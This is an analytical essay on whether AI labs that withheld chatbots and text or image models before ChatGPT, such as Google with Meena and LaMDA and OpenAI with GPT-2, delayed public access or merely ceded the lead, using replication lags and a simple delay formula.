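# Whether AI labs that held back chatbots before 2023 delayed them or only gave up the lead

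## The question, and how to tell a delay from a change of leader

The American company OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions and requests in conversation. At least two other companies already had chatbots. Google had LaMDA but had not put it on general release. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded, trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), gave safety research priority over public deployment. According to TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, Google had promised conversational search for years and then stood by while another firm delivered it.

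A holdback is a lab's decision to keep a working model from the public, or to limit access to it, whatever the motive. The holdbacks before ChatGPT may have delayed capable chatbots (general-purpose conversational systems about as good as ChatGPT at its launch), or they may have changed little except which company came first. The answer matters to any AI developer considering slowing down while its competitors carry on. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objects to treating a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all. She writes that real-world effects often come down to finite quantities, and here the quantity is the length of any delay to chatbots, in months.

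### From language model to chatbot

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A lab trains it on a vast quantity of text by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. The finished model can continue any text plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a user wants, because predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from following an instruction. For example, it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

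*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI closed this gap for GPT-3, its language model with 175 billion parameters. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained the model to imitate them, a step called instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked competing answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained another network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. Training against human rankings like this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

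The gain was large for so little data. Human raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they chose the tuned model 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. A lab that already had a large model was therefore fairly close to having a chatbot, and from March 2022 it could read how the tuning was done. But OpenAI had one advantage that others could not copy from a paper, because most of the prompts came from customers who were already using its models.

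OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method. OpenAI (2022) explained at the launch that trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and that the company mixed these with the earlier instruction data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind, Google's sister company, had recently introduced Sparrow, another chatbot trained with human feedback.

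A trained model can stay inside the company, go to a few outsiders, or go to everybody. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted on the developer's own servers, available to other software through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. DeepMind's language model Gopher was fully closed. GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, had a staged release, with OpenAI putting out four sizes over nine months. Access can also be limited to a few outsiders, such as the novelist Robin Sloan, who was trying out an AI writing assistant from Google's researchers before ChatGPT was available to the public (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

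These stages make it hard to say when a chatbot was ready. The model underneath ChatGPT belongs to a series that finished training in early 2022, but part of the time before the November release went into preparing it for release, such as collecting conversations and running several rounds of RLHF. The readiness date, when a lab could have released a system if it had chosen to, is some time after training ends, and labs seldom announce it.

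### Three things a holdback might delay

Public arrival is the date when the first lab opens a capable chatbot to the general public. The commercial race begins when companies start to set budgets, staffing and release dates based on what their competitors are doing. Frontier progress is how fast the most capable models improve, whether or not anyone outside the labs can use them.

The launch of ChatGPT changed when the public got a chatbot far more than it advanced the frontier. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had announced text-davinci-003, another model in the GPT-3.5 series, on the Monday of that week, so OpenAI's most advanced technique was already in a model for developers. Anthropic, by contrast, trained a strong model, Claude, in the spring without giving the public any more access to chatbots. A race can also begin without a public product if a private demonstration alarms a competitor's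 executives, and a public product can be available for months without starting a race.

Holding back a release therefore need not slow research. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* distinguishes stopping deployment from stopping training. To the extent that labs learn from training, a lab with nothing on the market still learns how to build stronger models. The essay also lists ways that products contribute to progress. A successful product brings in revenue and investors, attracts researchers, and generates data on how people use it. If these effects are large, a six-month delay in release means six months without the money and talent that would have followed, but if they are small, labs keep training privately and the frontier advances almost as fast.

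The closed-door case raises the problem of overhang, capability that exists but is not yet in use, so that later progress can come in a jump. AI Impacts uses the term more narrowly, for a situation in which a leading lab could quickly make its systems more capable if it wanted to and had permission, mainly by using more computing power in training. It describes two simplified versions of a pause lasting a time t. In one, progress resumes at its old rate and every later milestone comes t later. In the other, the lab jumps to the level it would have reached without the pause, which then has no lasting effect. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two, but leans away from full catch-up because a lab that pauses also forgoes revenue, experience and data that would have sped up its next model.

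People who think overhang makes slowing down harmful need to argue that the jump does more harm than the delay does good. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that this puts a second-order effect above the first-order one, which is sometimes right but has to be shown in each case. When labs hold back only the release, the jump is mostly in what the public and investors know, because the models have been improving all along.

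### The arithmetic of public arrival

Public arrival is the earliest release date among all labs. Suppose that one lab is ready first, at date r, and holds back for a time h. Let M be the date on which the earliest rival releases. Then

delay = min(r + h, M) − r

where "min" picks the earlier of the two dates. The lead changes hands if M comes before r + h.

Suppose Lab A could release a chatbot in January but decides to wait 14 months, until March of the following year, and a rival releases one in July. The public gets a chatbot six months later than it could have. A's remaining eight months of waiting add nothing to that delay and only put A further behind the rival. The table varies the two release dates, always with A ready in January of year 1.

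| A's planned holdback | Rival's release | Public arrival | Delay | First to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | July, year 1 | May, year 1 | 4 months | Lab A |
| 14 months | July, year 1 | July, year 1 | 6 months | Rival |
| 14 months | February, year 1 | February, year 1 | 1 month | Rival |
| 14 months | September, year 2 | March, year 2 | 14 months | Lab A |

A delay and a change of leader can occur together, as in the second row. However long A holds back, the delay can't exceed the time between r and M, which is A's lead over the nearest competitor willing to release. The pessimism of *Who Can Say No?* fits the third row, where M follows r almost at once.

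More competitors generally mean a shorter distance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the same logic to the release of models that both attackers and defenders could use. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability, and anyone else waits until the first of their routes comes through. If each route has a constant chance per month of coming through, independently of the others, the rates add up. For chatbots, again with invented numbers, one rival with an expected wait of 24 months leaves room for a long delay, while four such rivals reduce the expected wait for the earliest of them to six months. But AI labs' readiness dates are probably not independent, because the labs read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people. If the dates bunch together, extra rivals shorten the wait by less than this calculation implies.

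### When the rival's date moves, and when several labs wait

M can change because of a reaction effect, which is a change in a rival's plans caused by what it knows or believes about another lab's system. A rival planning a July release may hear of A's unreleased chatbot and rush its own out in May, which cuts the delay from six months to four. If nothing on the market threatens it, the same rival may instead polish its product until November, which extends the delay to ten months.

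Theory does not settle whether rivals speed up or slow down when one lab holds back. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much computing power to put into research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If N labs start from equal positions and one restrains itself a little, its rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the stake each surviving lab keeps, and speed up when it is worth less. Rivals have a reason to slow down because their odds have improved and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But with three or more labs, they also have a reason to speed up, because an extra month of speed now adds more to their chance of winning. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the lone rival always slows. The threshold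 is three times the stake with three labs and eight times with four. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times the stake, so rivals do not react to a small restraint. The scenario is illustrative and concerns far more powerful systems, and nobody has fitted the model to the labs of 2022.

M can also move because a rival has less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. In the worked example, the follower is six months behind and owes 81% of its initial progress to learning from the leader. If the leader stops advancing, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn as the gap closes. A lab that withholds a chatbot from the public but publishes papers about it differs from the leader in this example, because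 it still gives its rivals plenty to learn from.

The formula still works for a past holdback, because the observed M already includes any reaction that took place. The reaction effect makes it harder for a lab to estimate M beforehand and for anyone to explain why M fell when it did.

The delays from several holdbacks also can't simply be added up, because each holdback's effect depends on what the other labs did. Suppose Lab A is ready in January and Lab B in April, but both hold back and Lab C releases in July. The whole delay is six months. If only A had released when ready, the public would have had a chatbot six months earlier, and if only B had, three months earlier, which adds up to nine months. If we start instead from a world where nobody holds back, A's holdback alone delays arrival by three months, until B releases, and B's alone delays nothing, because A is already on the market.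 The total is then three months, so there is no single correct share for either holdback. Gan had the same problem in the three-lab model when dividing the extra catastrophe risk of racing between two causes. Competition for the prize accounted for about 91% of that extra risk if removed first, and about 39% if removed second.

### Evidence about a world that did not happen

Company documents are the natural source of evidence for both the readiness date and the rival's reasons. They can establish some dates well, such as the end of training in early 2022 for the model series behind ChatGPT, but they are weaker evidence of intentions. Anthropic published its account of the first Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded, and the account gives the season when the model was trained but not the date when it was ready for public use. Even a plan written at the time would show only what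 a company intended, and companies can miss their own launch dates.

Participants remember things that the documents leave out. ITPro quotes Mustafa Suleyman on Google's LaMDA: "We were desperate to try and ship it. We couldn't ship it." If that is right, the obstacle was inside the company and the system was closer to release than outsiders could tell. But Suleyman was speaking in hindsight about a former employer, as head of AI at its competitor Microsoft. Wanting to ship the system also doesn't show that it could have withstood millions of users.

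Another approach measures replication lags, the time between one lab's first demonstration of a capability and another lab's matching it. Short lags suggest that M was never far behind r. But the second lab knew the capability was possible, and often knew how to achieve it, so the lag is weak evidence of how long it would have taken without the demonstration. The lag also depends on what the leader published. Solaiman notes that developers may withhold training code and technical details for reasons of competition, intellectual property or misuse. Lags also change. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) predicts that access to a given capability will spread to more developers over time, and therefore argues that a pause is likely to work only while few have that access. A lag measured in 2020 may overstate the lag in 2022.

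Some comparable cases in other technologies suggest that a rival is not always just behind. Grace cites penicillin, where Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She also lists cases of deliberate restraint, including the moratorium that recombinant DNA researchers organised among themselves. In that case, though, a whole profession stopped together, and several of her other examples involve a regulator. AI Impacts doubts that any close historical parallel exists even for a pause in training, let alone for one company keeping a finished product off the market while others build the same thing.

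All of this evidence comes through people with an interest in how it is read. A company that hesitated because a chatbot might embarrass it or hurt its existing business can later call that caution, which may improve its standing with investors, regulators and recruits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI firms, has accused Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety". Her complaint is about the company's later safety policies and doesn't establish its motives in 2022, but it is a fair reason not to treat any lab's description of itself as data. The formula gives the same delay for either motive. Motive matters more for estimating how long a lab would have kept waiting if no rival had released a chatbot. A firm worried about its revenue may change its mind as soon as the market looks promising, while one worried about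 starting a race has a reason to wait until another firm releases first.

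## Text and image models held back from 2019 to 2022, and how soon others matched them

AI labs held back text and image models before they held back chatbots. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Google withheld some of these models, released some in stages and opened others only to people on a waiting list. In most cases someone else soon built something similar, and the time this took gives a rough idea of how long a withheld model stays unmatched. It ranged from about two months for one of Google's image generators to nearly two years for an openly shared equivalent of GPT-3.

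### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of eight million web pages. It could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, although a good sample usually took a few tries. Shevlane notes in *Artefacts of Intelligence* that AI researchers routinely share their software openly. OpenAI instead released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and kept back the full model, the training code and the dataset. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company worried that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam and phishing messages.

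OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the work, and that its policy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. So from the start it aimed only for a delay. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, releasing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used them. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the February position. OpenAI also gave the two largest versions to partners in AI and security research before releasing them to the public.

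| Released | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 2019 | 1.558 billion | 100% |

OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters. It justified the May release partly by arguing that many others could already train a model about as good, so the progress of potential copiers influenced when OpenAI released its own. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind. The full model came out on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), nearly nine months after the announcement.

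By then the public already had a copy. In late August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. Google provided the computing through a programme for researchers, and Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued it at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model built by other researchers. They rebuilt the training data using OpenAI's method of collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most test datasets their copy predicted text about as well as the original.

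They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, but that many other people could have done what they did. They also thought large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, and that defenders therefore needed them too.

If GPT-2 was ready for release on the day OpenAI announced it, the public waited a little over six months for a model of that quality, until the students released their copy. OpenAI withheld the original for another ten weeks, but this didn't delay anyone who was content with the copy. OpenAI also kept its lead, because GPT-2 was at least six months old when the students matched it, and OpenAI was working on its successor.

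The six months partly reflect other groups' caution. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, and that some of them had also chosen a staged release. The capability therefore spread faster than public access to it. Engineering problems often slowed the groups trying to copy the model. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of a separate attempt, describes the documentation for Google's AI chips and software as confusing.

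The cost of training was a modest and shrinking obstacle to matching GPT-2. A developer whom Willison (2026) quotes can now reach GPT-2's level in about three hours for $73, and the developer calculates that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that average rate, the cost halves roughly every nine months, which is about as long as OpenAI held the model back.

In its follow-up reports, OpenAI said it had found little sign of the harms it had feared. By August it had found no malicious use of the versions then available, although its partners' research suggested that readers could find GPT-2's output as credible as *New York Times* articles. In November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or cases of such use. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

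For most of that time, however, OpenAI was looking for misuse of weaker versions, so the absence of harm could mean either that the model was fairly harmless or that the delay worked. Anyone could use the students' copy for ten weeks before the official release, and OpenAI still found no serious misuse. This suggests that the model was not very dangerous, though ten weeks is a short time to notice a disinformation campaign.

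### GPT-3 and the models that followed

GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper on 28 May 2020 but did not release the model. From June it offered access through an API, which ran the model on OpenAI's machines. This let OpenAI vet applicants, watch for abuse and cut users off, which it could not do with downloaded copies. Applicants joined a waiting list until OpenAI abolished it in November 2021.

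Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, examines how quickly others caught up. Cottier spent about 500 hours, mostly in 2022, compiling case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulting about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. In his database, he counts a model as GPT-3-like if it is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every word, and took at least about as much computing to train as GPT-3. He warns that much of the data is uncertain and that his estimates often span a factor of ten.

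| Event | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes Gopher, a better model | December 2020 | 7 |
| The South Korean company Naver announces HyperCLOVA, a comparable model | May 2021 | 12 |
| DeepMind publishes its paper on Gopher | December 2021 | 18 |
| Meta releases OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, to approved researchers | May 2022 | 23 |

How long it took to match GPT-3 depends on what counts as a match. A leading lab had a better model within seven months, but outsiders did not hear of a comparable one for 12 months, and researchers could not download an equivalent for 23 months. That equivalent, OPT-175B, was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. In mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone on the internet could download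 immediately.

The main obstacle was computing power. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and that computing for the whole project cost about $49 million, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Two years later Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final run for OPT-175B and $6 million in total, partly because chips had become more efficient. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips and built a model with only 20 billion parameters.

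The next obstacle was expertise. Cottier estimates that the core team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that a language model of this size would be so useful, and that making models larger would bring predictable gains. OpenAI gave them that insight when it published its results.

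### What more secrecy would have changed

A lab can withhold the model, the details of how it made the model, or the news that the model exists. For rivals like DeepMind, the news mattered most. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, parameters and computing), nobody else would have discovered either for six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

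He reached a similar figure for how much GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at Google and DeepMind. He started by asking when experts would have expected a model that used as much computing as GPT-3. Extending the average trend gave a date 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication. Allowing for the fact that leading models often run well ahead of the average gave two months. A researcher who had trained large models thought that GPT-3 had pushed other labs forward by about a year, which gave 12 months. Cottier weighted these figures at 30%, 50% and 20%:

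0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then cut the estimate to six months, partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him she had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Another reason was that interest in large language models had been growing at the leading labs since about 2018. He also widened the range to one to 18 months, because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

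This is an informed guess. Equal weights would have given a starting figure of 13 months, and putting all the weight on the second method would have given two months. But testimony from inside DeepMind supports some effect. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, said that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

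Technical details mattered more to smaller groups. Cottier estimates that publishing all the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, saves a group copying the model about 8% of the computing cost. The lack of openly available training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. Withholding the trained model probably barely slowed Google or DeepMind, which could train better ones.

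Limited access through the API protected GPT-3 from copying and misuse, but it also drew attention to the model. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and Google searches for the model stayed very low for about six weeks. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when a few enthusiasts with early API access began to post examples on Twitter, including working code that GPT-3 had written.

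### Gopher's year in private

DeepMind finished Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in December 2020 and published nothing about it for a year. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have had the paper ready nine months sooner, and that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner. Irving told him that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code, data and trained model to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without further work on alignment. Cottier suspects that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason.

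The year-long delay in publishing had little effect on what the public could use, since OpenAI was already giving people access to GPT-3 and DeepMind was not planning a product. It did keep other labs from learning sooner that a larger model had beaten GPT-3 and what DeepMind had found about how to train one. Cottier thinks the late publication of both papers probably slowed other developers significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

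DeepMind waited until December 2021 to publish, although Naver, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all announced models of GPT-3's size or larger earlier that year. No competitor forced it to publish. It gave up some of the credit for being early but did not fall behind technically.

Gopher also shows how misleading publication dates can be. DeepMind took seven months to answer GPT-3, but going by its papers, it seemed to have taken 18. A lab that holds back a model may therefore have a rival much closer behind than it realises, because the rival may be holding back too.

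But the seven months are counted from GPT-3's publication, and OpenAI had finished training the model before then. Cottier guesses, with little confidence, that it finished seven months earlier. If so, DeepMind finished its model about 14 months after OpenAI finished GPT-3. The two corrections change the estimated gap in opposite directions, and neither could have been made from the public record at the time.

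### Image generators in 2022

Competition ended the wait much faster for image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and at first gave access to only a few hundred people. By May it was adding up to a thousand a week from a waiting list. Google announced Imagen on 23 May and Parti on 22 June but released neither, citing the risk of misuse and the stereotypes such models learn from images and captions on the web. In Google's own tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's.

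Smaller companies were less hesitant. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public on 12 July through the chat service Discord. On 22 August Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, modify and run on a good home graphics card. OpenAI had announced on 20 July that it would invite a million people from the waiting list for DALL-E 2, and it dropped the list on 28 September. By then DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users.

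The general public got access to Midjourney a little over three months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and to Stable Diffusion four and a half months after. Midjourney came about seven weeks after Google announced Imagen and three weeks after it announced Parti. Stable Diffusion came about three months after Imagen's announcement and two months after Parti's. If OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in April, Google's caution would not have affected when the public first got a good image generator.

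These figures are only a rough guide. OpenAI may not have had the computing capacity to serve millions of people in April, so part of the wait may not have been a choice. But people who wanted pictures as good as Imagen's may have had to wait longer than these dates imply, because the early public tools were often worse at following complicated descriptions.

Stable Diffusion was developed in parallel with DALL-E 2, not copied from it. Its developers included researchers at the University of Munich and the company Runway, who had published the underlying method in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, put the computing cost of training at about $600,000, roughly a twentieth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run. Stable Diffusion might have reached the public at about the same time even if DALL-E 2 had never existed.

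Even so, the developers had help from OpenAI and Google, which withheld their finished image generators but had already made some of the parts and methods public. Stable Diffusion interprets a user's description with part of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained and released openly. The developers left this part unchanged while they trained the rest, and they mention in their notes on the model that Google did the same with the text component in Imagen.

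Stable Diffusion may have hastened the end of OpenAI's waiting list, which came five weeks after the model's release. But OpenAI attributed the change to safety measures it had improved by watching early users, and it had begun admitting people in large numbers a month before Stable Diffusion came out. Competition may have played some part even then, since Midjourney had opened eight days before that expansion. Google, by contrast, made no general release of Imagen or Parti in 2022.

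The change of leader was clearer than the delay. In April 2022 OpenAI had the best-known image generator, but by the autumn developers who wanted to build on such a model were mostly using Stable Diffusion because they could modify it. By holding back their models, OpenAI and Google delayed the arrival of a freely available tool by a few months and let a start-up set the terms of its release.

### From these lags to chatbots

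The text-model lags mostly come from labs that were trying to match a published result. Gokaslan and Cohen had a paper to work from, and Meta had GPT-3's hyperparameters. Google gave rivals similar help by publishing research on its chatbots Meena and LaMDA. Rivals should take longer to match a lab that publishes nothing. Based on Cottier's estimate for GPT-3, full secrecy might add about six months to the lag, with a wide margin of error.

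Secrets are also hard to keep. Cottier found no case of anyone stealing or leaking a trained model of GPT-3's class, but information about a model leaks more easily than the model itself. He points to a magazine article from early 2020 that seems to describe OpenAI's first DALL-E, or early work towards it, 11 months before the company announced it. Researchers also change employers, as Irving did. Cottier could not tell how much the paper, the publicity and inside knowledge each contributed to GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind.

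Labs that already had a large language model could probably have matched a chatbot faster than others matched GPT-3. Most of those 23 months went into finding the money, chips and people to train a very large model. At least nine GPT-3-like models existed by the time Meta released OPT-175B, and to make a chatbot, their developers only had to tune them, which cost much less.

Running the finished system was affordable too. Cottier estimated that computing for the largest practical deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about 20% as much as the computing needed to develop it.

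The image generators are a poor guide to chatbots for a different reason. Stable Diffusion could end the wait because people were able to run it at home on a graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. A model with 175 billion parameters needs about 350 gigabytes at the usual precision, and the largest home graphics cards of 2022 had 24. An open release of a chatbot that size would have reached researchers and companies first, and the general public would still have needed somebody to pay for the servers. The only possible rivals were therefore firms that had money and were willing to accept the risk.

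The technical lags don't show whether a lab was willing to release its model. DeepMind could match GPT-3 within seven months, but it never offered Gopher to the public. Between 2020 and 2022, the labs best able to release a rival system often held back.

The lags have also become much shorter since then. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The gap varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind. Both lags are far shorter than the 23 months that researchers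 waited for a downloadable match to GPT-3.

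## Google's Meena and LaMDA

In January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, Google published a paper about Meena, a chatbot that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Google later showed an improved version, LaMDA, on stage, but repeatedly refused its developers' requests to let the public use the chatbot. Google's system was ready for conversation, unlike GPT-3 and Gopher, which were language models that somebody would still have had to turn into chatbots. Google's refusals could therefore have delayed public access by years, depending on how good its chatbot was.

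### Meena

Google has worked on chatbots since at least 2013, when it hired the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. He worked on several, including one named Danielle after a novel he was writing. Meena began later, as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Noam Shazeer, a colleague who later joined him, told Business Insider (2023) that De Freitas had recruited "an army of 20% helpers". Google allowed employees to spend a fifth of their working time on side projects, but Shazeer said these helpers ignored their main jobs to help De Freitas.

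*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena. (Adiwardana is De Freitas's other surname.) The team trained Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It predicted each reply from up to seven earlier turns of the conversation. Meena was a single neural network that learned everything from examples, whereas many older chatbots used hand-written rules or picked from stored answers.

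To measure Meena's quality, the team asked people whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. The team included the second question to catch evasive chatbots. They built a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible but none specific, so it scored 35%.

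In free conversation, people talking to each other scored 86%, Meena 79%, and the best of the older chatbots about 56%. Meena scored 72% without its filter and improved way of choosing replies.

Most of this was small talk. The judges were supposed to mark false statements as not making sense, but the fixed set of test conversations included questions such as "Do you like cats?", and the score did not measure whether Meena could summarise a document or write a computer program. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, an April 2020 paper on a competing system, notes that employees conducted the conversations and knew which chatbot they were talking to, since some of them opened with "Hi Meena!". Google also kept back the model, the fixed test set and the exact wording of what it had asked the judges, which made the result hard to check. The 79% is good evidence that Meena was a better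 conversationalist than its predecessors, but little evidence of how useful it would have been.

### The refusals, and LaMDA

The fullest account of what happened inside the company is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2023 that Fox Business republished. Much of it relies on unnamed sources, but one, Gaurav Nemade, gave his name. He co-wrote the Meena paper and was a product manager on the chatbot until 2020. He said the team had wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Pichai had announced those principles in 2018, around the time employees were protesting against Google's work on military drones.

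Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped develop the Transformer, the type of neural network that underlies GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Shazeer and De Freitas pushed Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later to release a public demonstration. More than 500 million people a month were using Assistant for simple tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with using LaMDA to answer users' questions, but executives would not agree to a public demonstration.

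Google announced LaMDA at its annual conference in May 2021. Pichai played two recorded conversations in which the chatbot answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. According to Fox Business, researchers had prepared the examples only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. So the announcement doesn't look like the first stage of a planned launch.

The paper on the system, *LaMDA*, followed in January 2022. In May 2022 Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app that let people try a restricted form of LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed that year after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered releasing a version at its May conference but changed its mind when his claims began to cause controversy internally. Google rejected his claims about LaMDA, and he had his own dispute with the company, so his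 account of its release plans calls for some caution.

By then Shazeer and De Freitas had gone. Pichai had personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA, but had not promised to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. In September 2022 they opened a test version of their service, Character.AI, to the public. Anyone who registered could talk to imitations of people such as Albert Einstein or Elon Musk, or create a new character. The service had hundreds of thousands of user interactions in its first three weeks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. The two researchers had released a public chatbot about ten months after founding their company and at least two months before ChatGPT came out.

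At a Google all-hands meeting in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's launch, one of the most popular questions from employees was "Is this a missed opportunity for Google, considering we've had Lamda for a while?" (Newsio, 2022, republishing CNBC's report). Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would harm it more because people relied on its answers. Dean said that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively. He joked that a model that was unreliable on facts might answer that elephants lay the largest eggs. He added that Google wanted language models to feature more prominently in its products, but that the technology was not yet good enough for a broad release.

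### Safety, reputation and money

A company shows restraint if it holds back a potentially profitable product because the product might harm other people. Only some of Google's reported motives for holding back Meena and LaMDA fit that description.

Concern for safety and fairness is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Nemade, who had worked on the project, described a reason that Google's leaders gave in or before 2020, when they had no rival's success to make excuses for. Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Google's search business, gave a similar reason in court in October 2023. He testified that Google thought it "not quite yet responsible" to put the technology in front of users, because of concerns about factual accuracy and toxicity (Fortune, 2023). But he was testifying in the US government's antitrust case against Google, where responsibility was a more convenient explanation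 than a lack of competition.

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complaining to colleagues about it. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. The dispute made language models a source of bad publicity for Google before it had released a chatbot.

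Fear of more bad publicity is the motive with the widest support. Executives named it in December 2022, Shazeer named it after leaving, and employees had worried about bad publicity since 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into praising Hitler. This motive is self-interested, but it can protect the public as a safety rule would, because offensive or false answers would have embarrassed Google. The protection lasts only while the embarrassment would outweigh the gain, which depends on competitors. Once people had accepted ChatGPT despite its mistakes, similar mistakes by a Google chatbot were less of a scandal.

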